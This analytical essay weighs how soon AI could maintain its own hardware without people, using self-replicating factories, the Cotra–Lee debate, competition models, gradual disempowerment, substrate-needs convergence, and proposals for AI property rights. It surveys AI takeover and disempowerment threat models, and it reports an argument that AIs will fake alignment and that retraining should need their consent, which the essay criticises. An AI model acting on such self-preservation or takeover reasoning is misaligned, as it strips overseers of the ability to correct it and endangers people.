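To avoid shutting down, the systems would have to repair and eventually replace all the equipment they run on. They could grow at first by making their software more efficient, so that more copies fit on the same chips. After that they would need to mine more quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and build more data centres and power stations. Over longer periods they might have to find substitutes for materials that ran out, or protect themselves from solar storms and their own pollution. Cotra wrote in January 2026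 that AI clearly did not yet have the necessary abilities.

The ability to run power stations with robots would not make AI self-sufficient if nobody had built the robots and people still ran the stations. Cotra chose self-sufficiency as a milestone partly because AI systems that killed everyone before reaching it would also destroy themselves. She accepts that they might take control of the world earlier, while they still needed people for physical work.

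A self-sufficient population of AI systems would come close to meeting the self-maintenance account of agency, because it would produce its own parts and would fall apart if it stopped doing so. No single system in it would have to meet that standard.

### A machine that builds its own copy

In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann worked out how a machine could build a complete copy of itself. His design has four parts:

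1. The constructor builds any machine it has a description of, as long as the right parts are available.
2. The copier duplicates a description without acting on it.
3. The controller runs the constructor and then the copier, puts the copied description into the new machine, and switches the new machine on.
4. The description specifies the constructor, the copier and the controller.

Von Neumann's self-copying machine carries a description of all its parts except the description itself. It uses this description twice, first as instructions to follow and then as a string of symbols to copy. This answers an old objection that such a machine seems to need a description of itself, which must contain a description of the description, and so on forever. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions*, the report of a NASA study, explains this objection (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982). Cells use DNA in much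 the same way, reading it to make proteins and copying it when they divide.

Von Neumann imagined his self-reproducing machine in a "sea" of spare parts. It picks up a part, checks whether its instructions call for it, and throws it back if they don't. He later made the idea mathematically rigorous with a cellular automaton, a grid like Lenia's, in which each cell could be in one of 29 states.

Von Neumann's work shows that self-copying machines are logically possible, but his machine is surrounded by a sea of ready-made parts, which makes the job much easier. Freitas and Gilbreath give the extreme example of a robot that "reproduces" by inserting a fuse into another robot that is otherwise complete. An AI agent that copies its files onto a rented server is in a similar position, since somebody else has already built the server.

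### Closure

Participants in a 1980 NASA study proposed landing a 100-ton factory on the Moon that would make more factories out of lunar soil. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) explains the appeal by citing an earlier working group's estimate that, starting with 100 tons of machinery, an ordinary factory would need 6,000 years to make a million tons of solar cells, while one that copied itself would need less than 20.

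The Moon has no stock of ready-made parts, so the factory would have to supply everything needed to build another. The study called this closure and divided it into matter, energy and information. The factory must be able to make and assemble every part, power the work, and control it.

Closure is hard to design because each solution can create another problem. If the factory cannot make a certain bearing, designers can add a machine that makes it, but then the factory must be able to make that machine too. Freitas and Merkle compare this to writing a sentence that correctly counts its own letters, where each correction changes the count.

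Freitas and Gilbreath give a condition for the process to come to an end. Suppose a design starts with 1,000 parts, and making each part requires r new parts on average. Those new parts require others at the same rate, so the total is:

1,000 × (1 + r + r² + ...) = 1,000 ÷ (1 − r), if r is less than 1

The factory needs 2,000 parts at r = 0.5, 10,000 at r = 0.9, and infinitely many at r = 1. Nobody in the study knew how small a self-sufficient "machine economy" could be.

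Freitas and Merkle argue that full closure must be possible because the factories of the United States, taken together, can make more factories. But people work in those factories, so the example shows that people and machines can achieve closure together and leaves open whether machines could do it alone. This hardly matters for a factory on the Moon, which people can control from Earth, but self-sufficient AI would need machines to achieve closure without people.

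Early studies of manufacturing in space estimated that a factory could reach 90–96% closure, the share of its own parts that it can make. Engineers called the rest "vitamin parts", after the vitamins that people need but cannot make. These included ball bearings, precision instruments and, most importantly, microelectronics, because making a few ounces of chips takes many tons of equipment. A lunar factory could import chips because they weigh very little, but a self-sufficient AI would have to make the chips it runs on.

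The last few per cent of closure also require the most raw material. Freitas and Gilbreath report that a lunar factory would have to process only 2 to 14 kg of soil for each kilogram of product to reach more than 90% closure. To get all the chemical elements it needs from the soil, a factory with a simple 18-element design would have to process 45 kg per kilogram of product, and one with the same mix of 84 elements as American industry would have to process almost 3,000 kg.

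### When the last 1% runs out

A factory on the Moon could run by making 96% of what it needs and importing the rest from Earth. If everyone on Earth died, the factory would have only its existing stocks of the supplies it couldn't make.

Suppose an AI population needs 1,000 tons of replacement parts a year. It can make 990 tons of them and has a 30-ton stock of the parts it can't make, enough for three years. After that, the population would fall below 99% of its former size, because a robot without a control chip doesn't work. The stock would last thirty years if the population could make 99.9% of its parts, or if the stock were ten times as large. Salvaging parts from broken machines would also make it last longer. But if the population doubled every year, it would use 10 tons of the stock in the first year and 20 in the second, and run out after two years.

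An AI that maintains its own hardware must also replace parts as fast as they wear out. If robots last two years and their ages are evenly spread, 500 out of every 1,000 wear out each year. Each robot must therefore build an average of at least half a robot per year to keep their numbers steady. This is similar to the requirement that an agent's copies start faster than people remove them.

Producing half a robot a year includes all the work behind each robot, such as mining the metal and making the chips. Robots would also have to maintain power stations, data centres and roads. If that took 80% of a robot's time, a robot that lasted two years would have about five months to produce its successor. A robot that lasted ten years would have two years.

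### Ten years or fifty?

*How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* is a 2026 debate between Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, about how soon AI could become self-sufficient. Cotra thinks this is more likely than not within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within twenty. His median is fifty years, and he gives a 10 or 20% chance that it never happens.

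Lee is cautious because earlier robots spread more slowly than he expected. Six years before the debate, he wrote about Starship, a company whose small wheeled robots deliver lunches along pavements. The robots worked well, and he expected to see them everywhere soon. Starship has grown a great deal since, but its robots are still not everywhere, and Lee cannot say exactly why. Waymo's driverless taxis also work, and he expects them to take years more to spread.

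The history of self-copying factories offers some support for this. Freitas and Merkle recount that in 1979 the head of NASA, Robert Frosch, said the technology was already available and that development could take "a decade or so". But NASA never funded the project, so his forecast was never properly tested. Cotra expects the AI industry to behave differently, because AI companies are already trying to automate their own work. She doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay widespread use within the industry by more than a couple of years once AI could do that work.

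According to Cotra, companies already make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots, but the robots are not very useful yet. She suspects the main problem is their "brains". Lee thinks the bodies are also far from good enough. A robot can dance but struggles to pick something up without crushing it, while a human hand has a great many touch sensors and very fine control. The roboticist Rodney Brooks has argued that a robot would need to learn from recordings of what a hand feels, and that engineers lack even the sensors to make them. One reply is that a robot could use other kinds of sensors, much as driverless cars use radar and lasers to make up for cameras that are worse than human eyes.

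An experiment could help show whether software or hands are holding robots back. A skilled worker could try to do a repair job by operating a robot remotely. If the worker succeeded, the robot might need only better software. Lee also concedes that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most jobs if someone redesigned the world's machines with bigger knobs, so hands may matter less than they seem to.

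Lee imagines a robot that works for a week before a motor in its elbow wears out. 100 million such robots would need 5.2 billion repairs a year. If each repair took another robot a day, a seventh of the robots' working time would go to repairs. If each took a week, they would have no time for anything else. By comparison, Lee says, a human body can work for ten to thirty years with the right inputs.

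Cotra suggests that if people agreed that robot bodies were good enough and production was doubling every year, they should extrapolate the trend, as they would for solar panels or batteries. If factories made 10,000 good robots in the first year and doubled their output annually, they would have made about 10 million after ten years. If each robot lasted two years, about 7.7 million would still be working. Working 120 hours a week, they could do as much work as 23 million people working 40 hours a week.

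Cotra guesses that sustaining today's AI takes tens of millions of people, so there would be about enough robots. But the calculation generously assumes that today's robots are already as capable as people, that production keeps doubling, and that every robot works for the AI industry. Lee expects that getting from a prototype with all the human abilities to 100 million or a billion robots will take ten to twenty years, and he doesn't think such a prototype exists.

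Cotra and Lee also disagree about how many people AI would need before it could maintain its hardware alone. Cotra thinks a few thousand, directed by AI through cameras and earpieces, might be enough if millions of robots did the rest. Lee thinks it would take far more, because the jobs that robots can't finish are scattered around the world. If a mine in Chile needs a person, that person has to be there. He expects companies to automate 95–99% of each job and hire people for the remainder, which would preserve some of people's bargaining power because the mine would stop without them.

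**Tacit knowledge.** Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production. Thousands of workers know things that nobody has written down, such as which settings keep a particular machine from causing a particular fault. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on this work because automating it is profitable, and that AI may become good enough at learning to work out the rest by trial and error.

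Cotra's first answer is fairly strong for chip factories. AI companies want more chips than the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC can supply, and Lee agrees that building more factories would be profitable. He is less sure that automation would remove the bottleneck, because he suspects that most routine tasks in these factories are already automated and that the shortage is in people with rare expertise. There is also less incentive to automate a small firm that makes one kind of valve for the factory's pumps. Cotra's answer for such jobs is that general-purpose robots could learn them by trial and error, which takes time. If the AI needed four years to learn to make the valve but had only a three-year supply, it would run out of valves before it could make more.

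Events over the next few years could settle much of this disagreement. Lee and Cotra would both watch how many humanoid robots companies make and how well the robots work, and Lee would pay particular attention to cost and ease of repair. If robotics advanced quickly but companies made few humanoids, he would conclude that people still had an essential role. Cotra would count specialised machines as progress too. She would like someone to map the whole chain of AI production, work out how many people it needs, and track that number over time.

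### Twenty-one technologies

Yamakawa (2024), in *The Path to Self-Sustaining AI*, estimates that AI would probably take more than a century to become fully independent if it had no human support. He lists 21 technologies that it would need:

- Seven concern hardware, including self-repair, self-diagnosis, spare parts and self-replication.
- Three concern energy and raw materials.
- Two concern recognising and sensing the surroundings.
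- Four concern learning.
- Five concern communication and ethics.

Yamakawa asked versions of ChatGPT and Gemini to rate the difficulty of each problem from 1 (solvable within months or a few years) to 5 (possibly more than a century). The models rated each problem separately for AI with people on hand to help, with remote help, alone on Earth, and alone in space. In four of the five runs, the ratings rose as human help decreased. Self-replication, obtaining resources and ethics were rated among the hardest.

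In the fifth run, Gemini reversed the order and rated the technologies easiest for AI alone in space. It rated most of them at about 2.5, which would mean a few decades at most. An earlier Gemini run in a similar setting had given the opposite order, which suggests that the ratings are unreliable. Yamakawa instead looks for reasons why space might really be easier. One is that temperatures near Earth vary little, but in the next item on his list he names temperature changes as a main cause of breakdowns in space.

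The agreement among the other four runs is weaker evidence than agreement among four engineers, because the models probably learned from much of the same text. The list also includes things that self-sufficient AI wouldn't need. For example, the models rated following human ethics with no humans involved as the most difficult item, but an AI population that had outlived humanity could keep its power stations running without following human ethics.

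The estimate of a century is also for AI that has to develop these technologies by itself, whereas Cotra expects people to do much of the work because it is profitable. For AI with full human support, Yamakawa suggests several decades, which is closer to Lee's view. He warns readers not to trust the predictions much. The list of technologies is more useful than the dates, because engineers can check progress on each one.

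### Machines more like cells

AI might become self-sufficient through biotechnology before it could do so through robots. Cotra thinks that highly intelligent AI could direct laboratory research, with people and robots doing the experiments, and develop tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Eventually, she suggests in her original post, AI might run inside something like bacteria that replicates within hours using common elements such as carbon and oxygen. Lee doesn't rule this out but thinks it could take decades. He compares the human body to a bird, which aeroplanes outdo in some ways, although engineers are still far from building a machine that flies as efficiently and can land on a branch.

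Small machines can process their own weight in material much faster than large ones. Freitas and Merkle calculate that a chip-making machine weighing several tons and producing one chip a minute would take about 24 days to make its own weight in chips. A theoretical arm that placed a million atoms a second would handle its own weight in about four seconds, because it would consist of only four million atoms. A machine that can process its own weight in material can't necessarily build a working copy of itself, but the comparison shows why bacteria can multiply so much faster than factories.

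Cells also repair themselves in a way that present machines do not. A cell can keep working while it makes replacement parts with the same machinery it uses to grow. When a computer chip fails, somebody usually replaces the whole chip, and the equipment that made it may be on another continent.

A cell needs energy all the time to maintain itself. An AI population, like a robot vacuum with a flat battery, could survive power interruptions that would kill a living thing, as long as something still had enough power to switch it back on.

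A resting human body uses about 100 watts for everything it does, including thought and repair. A single AI chip can use several times that for calculation alone, not counting the energy needed to make its replacement.

Hossaini (2025), in *Modelling the Threat from AI*, argues that people worry too much about very intelligent machines and too little about machines that live like organisms. He contrasts bacteria with viruses, which also carry genetic information but can't process energy or reproduce outside another organism's cells. Bacteria also became successful agents long before anything on Earth could think. He says a simple robot that could gather its own energy and produce its own replacements could spread like smallpox or zebra mussels, an invasive shellfish, without being intelligent.

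Hossaini is right that reproduction doesn't require intelligence, but with his "if" he assumes away nearly everything that makes closure difficult. A zebra mussel can reproduce using what it finds in the water, but a simple robot made of steel and microchips would need mines and a chip factory, and running those without people would take a good deal of intelligence. His warning therefore applies better to the tiny machines that Cotra describes, which might need only a few common materials. Designing the first one would probably still take great intelligence, though its descendants could spread without any.

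He recommends engineering standards that would prohibit autonomous systems from gathering energy directly from their surroundings, along with audits of energy use to detect machines that had begun to sustain themselves. The prohibition seems to target the wrong machines. It would apply to a solar-powered robot lawnmower, which can't copy itself, but not to a self-copying factory that took its electricity from the grid. An audit would be more likely to detect the factory.

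## Competition, dependence and cooperation between AI and living things

Machines that ran their own mines and power stations would use land, water and energy that people and other living things also need. Whether they could all last together depends partly on what "together" means. Coexistence comes in at least three grades:

1. Biological life survives.
2. Humans survive.
3. Humans keep control of their affairs, which includes being able to change arrangements they dislike.

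Each grade of coexistence includes the weaker ones. The weakest requires very little, since bacteria live in rock kilometres below the surface. Humans might survive without most other species, relying on a few crops and whatever those crops need.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that people could permanently lose control while staying alive and prosperous. They also argue that a war or an economic collapse doesn't automatically kill everyone, because people live in many different places and adapt, so anyone who predicts extinction has to explain why people would fail to adapt and survive.

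### A model of two species

Ecologists have a standard model of competition, which Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra developed about a century ago. For people (H) and AI (A), it would look like this:

- dH/dt = r × H × (1 − H − aA)
- dA/dt = s × A × (1 − A − bH)

H and A are the sizes of the human and AI populations, each scaled so that it would reach 1 without the other. Their natural growth rates are r and s, respectively. The number a is how much each unit of AI reduces the room for people, and b is how much each unit of people reduces the room for AI.

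Suppose a and b are both 0.5. Growth stops when H + 0.5A = 1 and A + 0.5H = 1, so people and AI each settle at two thirds. If a rises to 1.5 while b stays at 0.5, the room left for people once AI reaches 1 is 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, so their numbers fall to zero.

The equations contain no term for hostility, and in both examples the growth rates affect only how soon the outcome arrives. Even mild competition can exclude people. If AI could reach 3 instead of 1, perhaps because it can also use deserts and the sea floor, an a of 0.5 would be enough to exclude people, since 1 − 0.5 × 3 is also less than zero.

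If each side helped the other as much as it hindered it in the first example (a = b = −0.5), both would settle at 2, twice what they could reach alone. But the model fits people and AI badly in several ways. People build AI, and today's AI would soon stop running without them, so the population it could reach alone is close to 0. The two also need partly different things, since AI doesn't need food and people have little use for ultra-pure quartz. And a and b can change, because people can pass laws and AI systems can revise their plans, which two species of beetle in a jar of flour can't do.

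### Bidding for land and energy

AI could crowd people out without attacking them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how AI systems might outcompete people for land, energy and raw materials. Necessities could then become too expensive for many people even as the economy grew. As people's share of spending shrank, businesses would also have less reason to maintain the supply chains that people need to survive.

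Suppose a field can grow wheat that people will buy for $1,000 a year, or hold solar panels whose electricity an AI company will buy for $5,000 a year. The owner could choose the panels for the extra income, without disliking people.

The sunlight reaching the Earth carries several thousand times as much energy as people use, but a growing population of machines could use up that surplus quickly. If an AI industry used as much energy as humanity does today and doubled its use every year, it would need all of that sunlight after about 13 years. The surplus therefore protects people in the long run only if the growth stops or moves into space.

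### What an hour of human work is worth

A worker who is worse than others at every task still has something to trade. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) cites the economics writer Noah Smith, who argues that most people might keep well-paid jobs even if AI did every task better, because the total amount of AI is limited.

Suppose an hour of AI time can produce either a chip design worth $1,000 or ten letters, while a person can write one letter an hour. Each letter the AI writes costs $100 in lost chip design, so a company would gain by paying a person less than $100 an hour to write letters. The AI writes letters faster, but the person has a comparative advantage in writing them, meaning they give up less to write each one.

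That $100 depends on AI time being scarce. If companies build so much computing that an extra hour costs $1, ten letters also cost $1, and an hour of the person's work is worth at most ten cents. The person still has a comparative advantage but can't live on the pay. Mohseni cites work by Restrepo and by Korinek and Suh in which, once machines can do every task, wages fall to the cost of the computing that replaces human work. Smith himself allows that his argument could fail if companies can turn energy into computing, because starving people to make more AI could then be profitable.

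Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, thinks people have a lasting advantage over AI because they care about other people. This might keep some actors and nurses employed, but their customers would need an income too. The economist Robin Hanson suggests that people could live on what they own, as retired people do, under a law that all parties accept. That would help people who own property, for as long as AI systems have a reason to respect their ownership.

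### The needs of silicon

Forrest Landry and Remmelt Ellen argue that even AI with goals we approve of would eventually make the Earth uninhabitable. Their argument, "substrate needs convergence", concerns AI that maintains and replaces its own hardware. *Substrate Needs Convergence*, a short introduction, extends the conclusion to all biological life. *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* sets the argument out in nine steps, which come to roughly this:

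1. No system can predict or control all its effects on the world.
2. Machinery that repairs, upgrades and copies itself will therefore change in ways that nobody intended.
3. Some of these changes will make parts of the machinery better at maintaining and multiplying themselves.
4. Selection will favour those parts over parts that serve the system's original goals.
5. Preventing this would take more control than any system can have.
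6. Machines need conditions that are incompatible with life, and they have a competitive advantage over it.
7. The machinery will therefore expand until it has destroyed all biological life.

This doesn't require any system to work out what would help it reach its goals, as instrumental convergence does. Remmelt Ellen, in *The convergent dynamic we missed*, gives the analogy of toxoplasma, a parasite that makes infected rats lose their fear of the smell of cats. A cat then eats the rat and becomes the parasite's new host. This happens even though the rat is far more capable than the parasite. On the self-maintenance definition of agency, the machinery's needs would be its intrinsic goals, whatever its designers had trained it to do.

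Landry estimates that selection of this kind would cause extinction across whole ecosystems in less than 500 years. Ellen explains the speed by saying that machines could reuse existing functions, copy code between standard parts, and make new hardware in days to months. These are good reasons to expect faster change than in biology, but the 500-year figure doesn't follow from them.

The argument depends mostly on step 5, which *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* does not try to prove. Step 5 doesn't follow from step 1, because a system can control enough without controlling everything. For example, inspectors who delete only some of a variant's copies can still stop it spreading. One commenter on Ellen's essay suggests that copies of an AI could keep checking one another's software and shut down any copy that had changed.

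Ellen replies that checks like these catch simple copying errors, but not faults in how a network of factories affects its surroundings. Correction also removes only the harmful parts it can detect, which leaves the others to spread. This is the best part of the case. Three checkers that each miss 1% of faults let through only one fault in a million if their misses are independent, but one in a hundred if they all miss the same faults. Even so, shared blind spots show only that control could fail in some systems, while step 5 is the claim that it must fail in every possible one.

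The discussion of *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* cites a Boeing aircraft that lost a door in flight, although the company and its regulator both had procedures that should have prevented it. The example supports the opposing view about equally well, since aircraft doors almost never come off in flight. Another commenter points out that an AI that cared about people could discover the danger for itself and shut down, but the reply is that by then the AI might also care about something else.

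Step 6 of Ellen's argument is weaker than it looks, because people work safely beside sealed equipment that makes silicon wafers using temperatures and chemicals that would kill them. Ellen could answer that people built the seals to protect people. Machines with no reason to protect anyone might let the chemicals out, and might last longer in air without the oxygen and damp that corrode metal. In that case, the threat to life would come from machines having no reason to keep these conditions away from living things, not from the chemistry alone.

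### Losing influence without a fight

The main argument of Kulveit and colleagues concerns the third grade of coexistence, control. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well, partly because people vote and choose what to buy.
2. They also serve people because they can't function without human work and thought.
3. AI will replace people in more and more roles.
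4. These systems will then have less reason to serve people, and people will have less power to correct them.
5. Because the systems influence one another, trouble in one will spread to the others.
6. People could therefore lose their influence permanently, and eventually even the means to stay alive.

In the United States, labour has received about 60% of GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. Businesses therefore need people as workers and customers. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, who can refuse to cooperate. Kulveit and colleagues compare a government funded by taxes on AI profits to "rentier states", which live on revenue from sources such as oil and depend less on their citizens.

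People as a whole could lose control even if AI systems had no goals of their own and each one did exactly what its owner asked.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people may live comfortably but direct less and less of the economy, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. Only absolute disempowerment threatens human survival. Governments could try to prevent it by taxing AI and paying everyone an income, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that people would then rely on a state that no longer needed them.

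Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that people in the scenario described by Kulveit and colleagues put up hardly any meaningful opposition. The scenario includes feedback that makes the problem worse, but none that slows it down. People also act on what they expect to happen. Customers who believe a bank will fail can make it fail by withdrawing their money, and people who expect AI to take away their influence may fight it long before it can do so.

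Kulveit and colleagues expect those who resist using AI to lose out to those who don't. This is more convincing for one company than for a whole country, which can change the rules for all its companies at once, although countries face the same pressure because they compete with one another. Norway has had large oil revenues for decades and is still a democracy, so a government that gets much of its money from sources other than its citizens can still answer to them. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil, and it still needs Norwegians to do most of the work. If Jedlička's objection is right, gradual disempowerment is less predictable but not necessarily less dangerous, because a serious conflict over AI could itself do great damage.

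### Wolves, bees and plankton

A more hopeful argument starts from the observation that other species and rival human groups often avoid catastrophic conflict even when their interests clash. Ethiopian wolves wander among gelada monkeys and leave their young alone, apparently because the monkeys help the wolves find rodents and the wolves keep other predators away. People mostly avoid jellyfish, ignore plankton, and protect bees because bees pollinate crops. Greater ability makes it easier to destroy a rival, but also easier to avoid one or cooperate with it, so on this view AI's abilities alone give no reason to expect a different pattern.

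Counting cases in this way is biased towards optimism, because the species around us are the ones that survived their neighbours. Indifference can also be deadly. People have harmed rainforest species by clearing land, though they had nothing against most of them. Even if encounters usually end well, that may not be enough when a catastrophe is permanent. If 99 of every 100 encounters end well, the chance that 100 independent encounters all end well is about 37%.

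Bees are the most encouraging comparison because they benefit from being useful to people, despite being much less capable. But people would have less reason to protect them if machines could pollinate crops more cheaply.

### When AI needs nobody

Mohseni models what happens to people when they stop being useful. In the model, people and AI divide a fixed stock of resources, and AI lets people do more with their share. If people can do ten times as much with the same resources, a tenth of the stock leaves them as well off as they were before AI.

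People in turn supply work and institutions that AI relies on. Let θ be the fraction of its full productivity that AI could achieve without them. If AI doesn't care about people at all, a trade can leave both sides better off only if

θ < 1 − the share that people need

The share of resources that AI gives people has to keep them as well off as before and sustain the work they do for AI. If a tenth covers both, trade can benefit both sides as long as AI would be less than 90% as productive without people. If AI would be just as productive without them (θ = 1), it would gain nothing by giving up those resources. This condition doesn't include how capable AI is. A highly capable AI has a reason to trade with people if it needs them to replace its chips, while a less capable one may have no reason to trade if it can replace its own.

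People might still get a good deal by threatening to do damage. If θ = 1 and people still need a tenth of the stock, a deal can leave them better off than before only if a breakdown in relations would reduce AI's output by more than a tenth. Mohseni assumes that the damage people could do would shrink as a fraction of that output as AI grew more capable.

A peaceful bargain with AI can also leave people worse off than if they had never built it. Someone who hands a wallet to a mugger prefers that to being stabbed, but is still worse off than if the mugging had never happened.

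Mohseni concludes that once people have lost both kinds of leverage, they can stay as well off as before only if AI is aligned with them, here meaning that it gives weight to their welfare. Where AI variants that keep more for themselves spread faster, alignment lasts only if someone reliably penalises unaligned variants. The model requires almost perfect alignment because of its assumption that AI's goals are insatiable. Gallow's example of a system that wants only a quart of milk would leave nearly everything to others. Mohseni also cites Barnett's argument that AI has less reason to harm people if it doesn't need them.

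Biology gives some support to Mohseni's conclusion, since cooperation between species often breaks down when one partner stops needing the other. The mitochondria in our cells, which descend from free-living bacteria, are a lasting exception, but most of their genes moved to the cell's nucleus, which put the host in control.

### Property rights for machines

The legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein, whose work Mohseni describes, propose giving AI systems the right to make contracts and own property. An AI that can't own anything has little to gain from keeping a bargain. If it could keep its earnings, it might do better by trading than by stealing. For example, an AI might be able to seize $50 now or earn $10 a year for as long as it keeps its word. Trade would bring in as much as theft after five years, and more after that.

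Salib and Goldstein exclude from their argument the most capable systems, which "may simply not need anything from humans". The law would protect these systems' property without giving them a reason to respect ours. Cooperation could break down before AI becomes that capable, because an AI whose power is growing can't credibly promise to keep today's terms once it is stronger. Mohseni takes this problem from the study of war, where a side that expects to decline may prefer to fight while it still can.

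*How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes identifying AI agents through legal entities called "A-corps", and considers the objection that this would hasten human disempowerment. It responds that governments could tax AI and redistribute the money, and that people could still vote and regulate AI. Kulveit and colleagues would doubt that voting could achieve much in a state that no longer depended on its voters.

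*Against Coercion* (2026) argues that AI systems that must follow human values, but have no right to apply them to themselves, will fake agreement and plot a takeover. It therefore proposes giving them legal personhood, including protection from interference without their consent. This might remove one motive for deception, but it would make mistakes harder to correct. For example, developers would need the CoinRun agent's consent to retrain it to go for the coin.

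### Identity papers for agents without owners

Ball would rather identify self-sovereign agents than ban them all. He thinks a full ban would push law-abiding agents into crime, much as the War on Drugs worsened some of the harms of the drug trade. His identity system would work roughly like this:

- Every agent has a unique identifier that it keeps permanently, as Americans keep a Social Security number.
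- If an agent works for a person, anyone who deals with it can see this, and the person can be held to account.
- Agents without owners have identifiers of their own. Those that commit crimes lose access to legal business and to their money, while the rest are free to trade.

Ball would still let people speak anonymously online, but not rent large amounts of computing power or order synthetic genetic material anonymously. He would also make it difficult for ownerless agents to buy houses or operate bulldozers.

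An honest agent would have something to lose under this system, but a dishonest one might get a new identifier. Ball considers punishing every ownerless agent that runs on the same model, which would give AI systems a reason to align their successors well. However, if 10,000 agents shared a model and each had a 0.1% chance of committing a crime in a given year, at least one would almost certainly do so, and the others would then gain nothing by behaving well. Ball accepts that the threshold for punishing them all would probably have to be much higher than one crime.

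He also admits that nobody is close to building such a system. If it worked, it could provide the reliable penalties that Mohseni's model requires, but only while agents needed banks and hosting companies that people controlled. Agents with their own mines and chip factories could ignore a blacklist.

### Living with something nobody controls

Yamakawa's work on symbiosis starts from the possibility that people can't control superintelligence at all. In *Toward the Post-Singularity Symbiosis Research*, Yamakawa, Hayashi and Okamoto (2024) propose a field of research on how to improve human survival and wellbeing in that situation. *Proposing the Post-Singularity Symbiotic Researches* acknowledges that people might instead halt its development or find a way to control it.

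As long as AI can't maintain its own hardware, people can bargain with it by offering physical help. Yamakawa notes that people might delay AI's independence to keep this leverage, but that doing so could entrench a conflict with AI systems that are meant to last. Helping AI become independent might avoid the conflict, but people would lose their leverage. They have this choice only until AI can maintain its own hardware, and Cotra and Lee disagree about when that might happen.

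The measures in *The 1st Intelligence Symbiosis Dialogue Report* include ways to guide AI towards ethics favourable to people, an "immune system" in which AI systems monitor and control rogue ones, and a treaty for joint defence. Yamakawa hopes friendly AI could also manage potentially catastrophic technologies, making people safer than they would be alone.

A commenter on *The Intelligence Symbiosis Manifesto* objects that equal coexistence with superintelligence would require solving the alignment or control problem first. Another commenter replies that Yamakawa doesn't assume equality and accepts that people may have little to offer. The objection still seems to apply to the immune system, which needs friendly AI systems to do the monitoring.

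Yamakawa (2025), in *Proposing a Vision for the "Necessary Alliance for Intelligence Advancement"*, suggests that advanced AI might converge on benevolent values under certain conditions. Such benevolence could outlast AI's need for people because it wouldn't depend on getting anything in return. This is still only a hypothesis, and neither goal misgeneralisation nor instrumental convergence gives much reason to expect AI to develop such values.

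### Life that cannot bargain

Most of these proposals leave out nearly every living thing. A salmon can't sell its labour, sign a contract or vote, so comparative advantage and property rights for AI don't directly help it. Kulveit and colleagues are mainly concerned with human influence. They compare people who have lost it to cattle on an industrial farm, which don't understand the system that feeds and houses them. Farm cattle exist in enormous numbers, so the comparison also suggests that survival alone can be worth little.

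Aligning AI with people would protect other species only as far as people care about them. An AI that did exactly what people wanted might drain a marsh to build a data centre because they wanted cheaper computing.

Substrate needs convergence and the competition model apply to living things in general. *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* also argues that people have a reason to stop before they ruin the living world, because they depend on it, and that AI would lack this restraint. AI that depends on people also depends indirectly on the plants and animals that people need. If AI became self-sufficient, other species would lose that protection at the same time as people lost their bargaining power.

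A more capable species can leave another alone because of its values, rather than out of need. Many Hindus in India, for example, refuse to eat cattle, although they could. But the cattle are safe only as long as those values last. Landry and Ellen argue that selection would wear such values away in self-maintaining machinery, so the example doesn't refute their argument unless there is some reason to reject step 5.

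In *Life revolution scenario*, Yamakawa and Matsuo take a much broader view of what should survive. They worry that people will destroy themselves with weapons of mass destruction or lose their dominant position to AI, and they propose handing power to a society of digital life so that life can continue. By that standard, life could continue in digital form after all biological life had died out, an outcome that would not meet even the weakest grade of coexistence.
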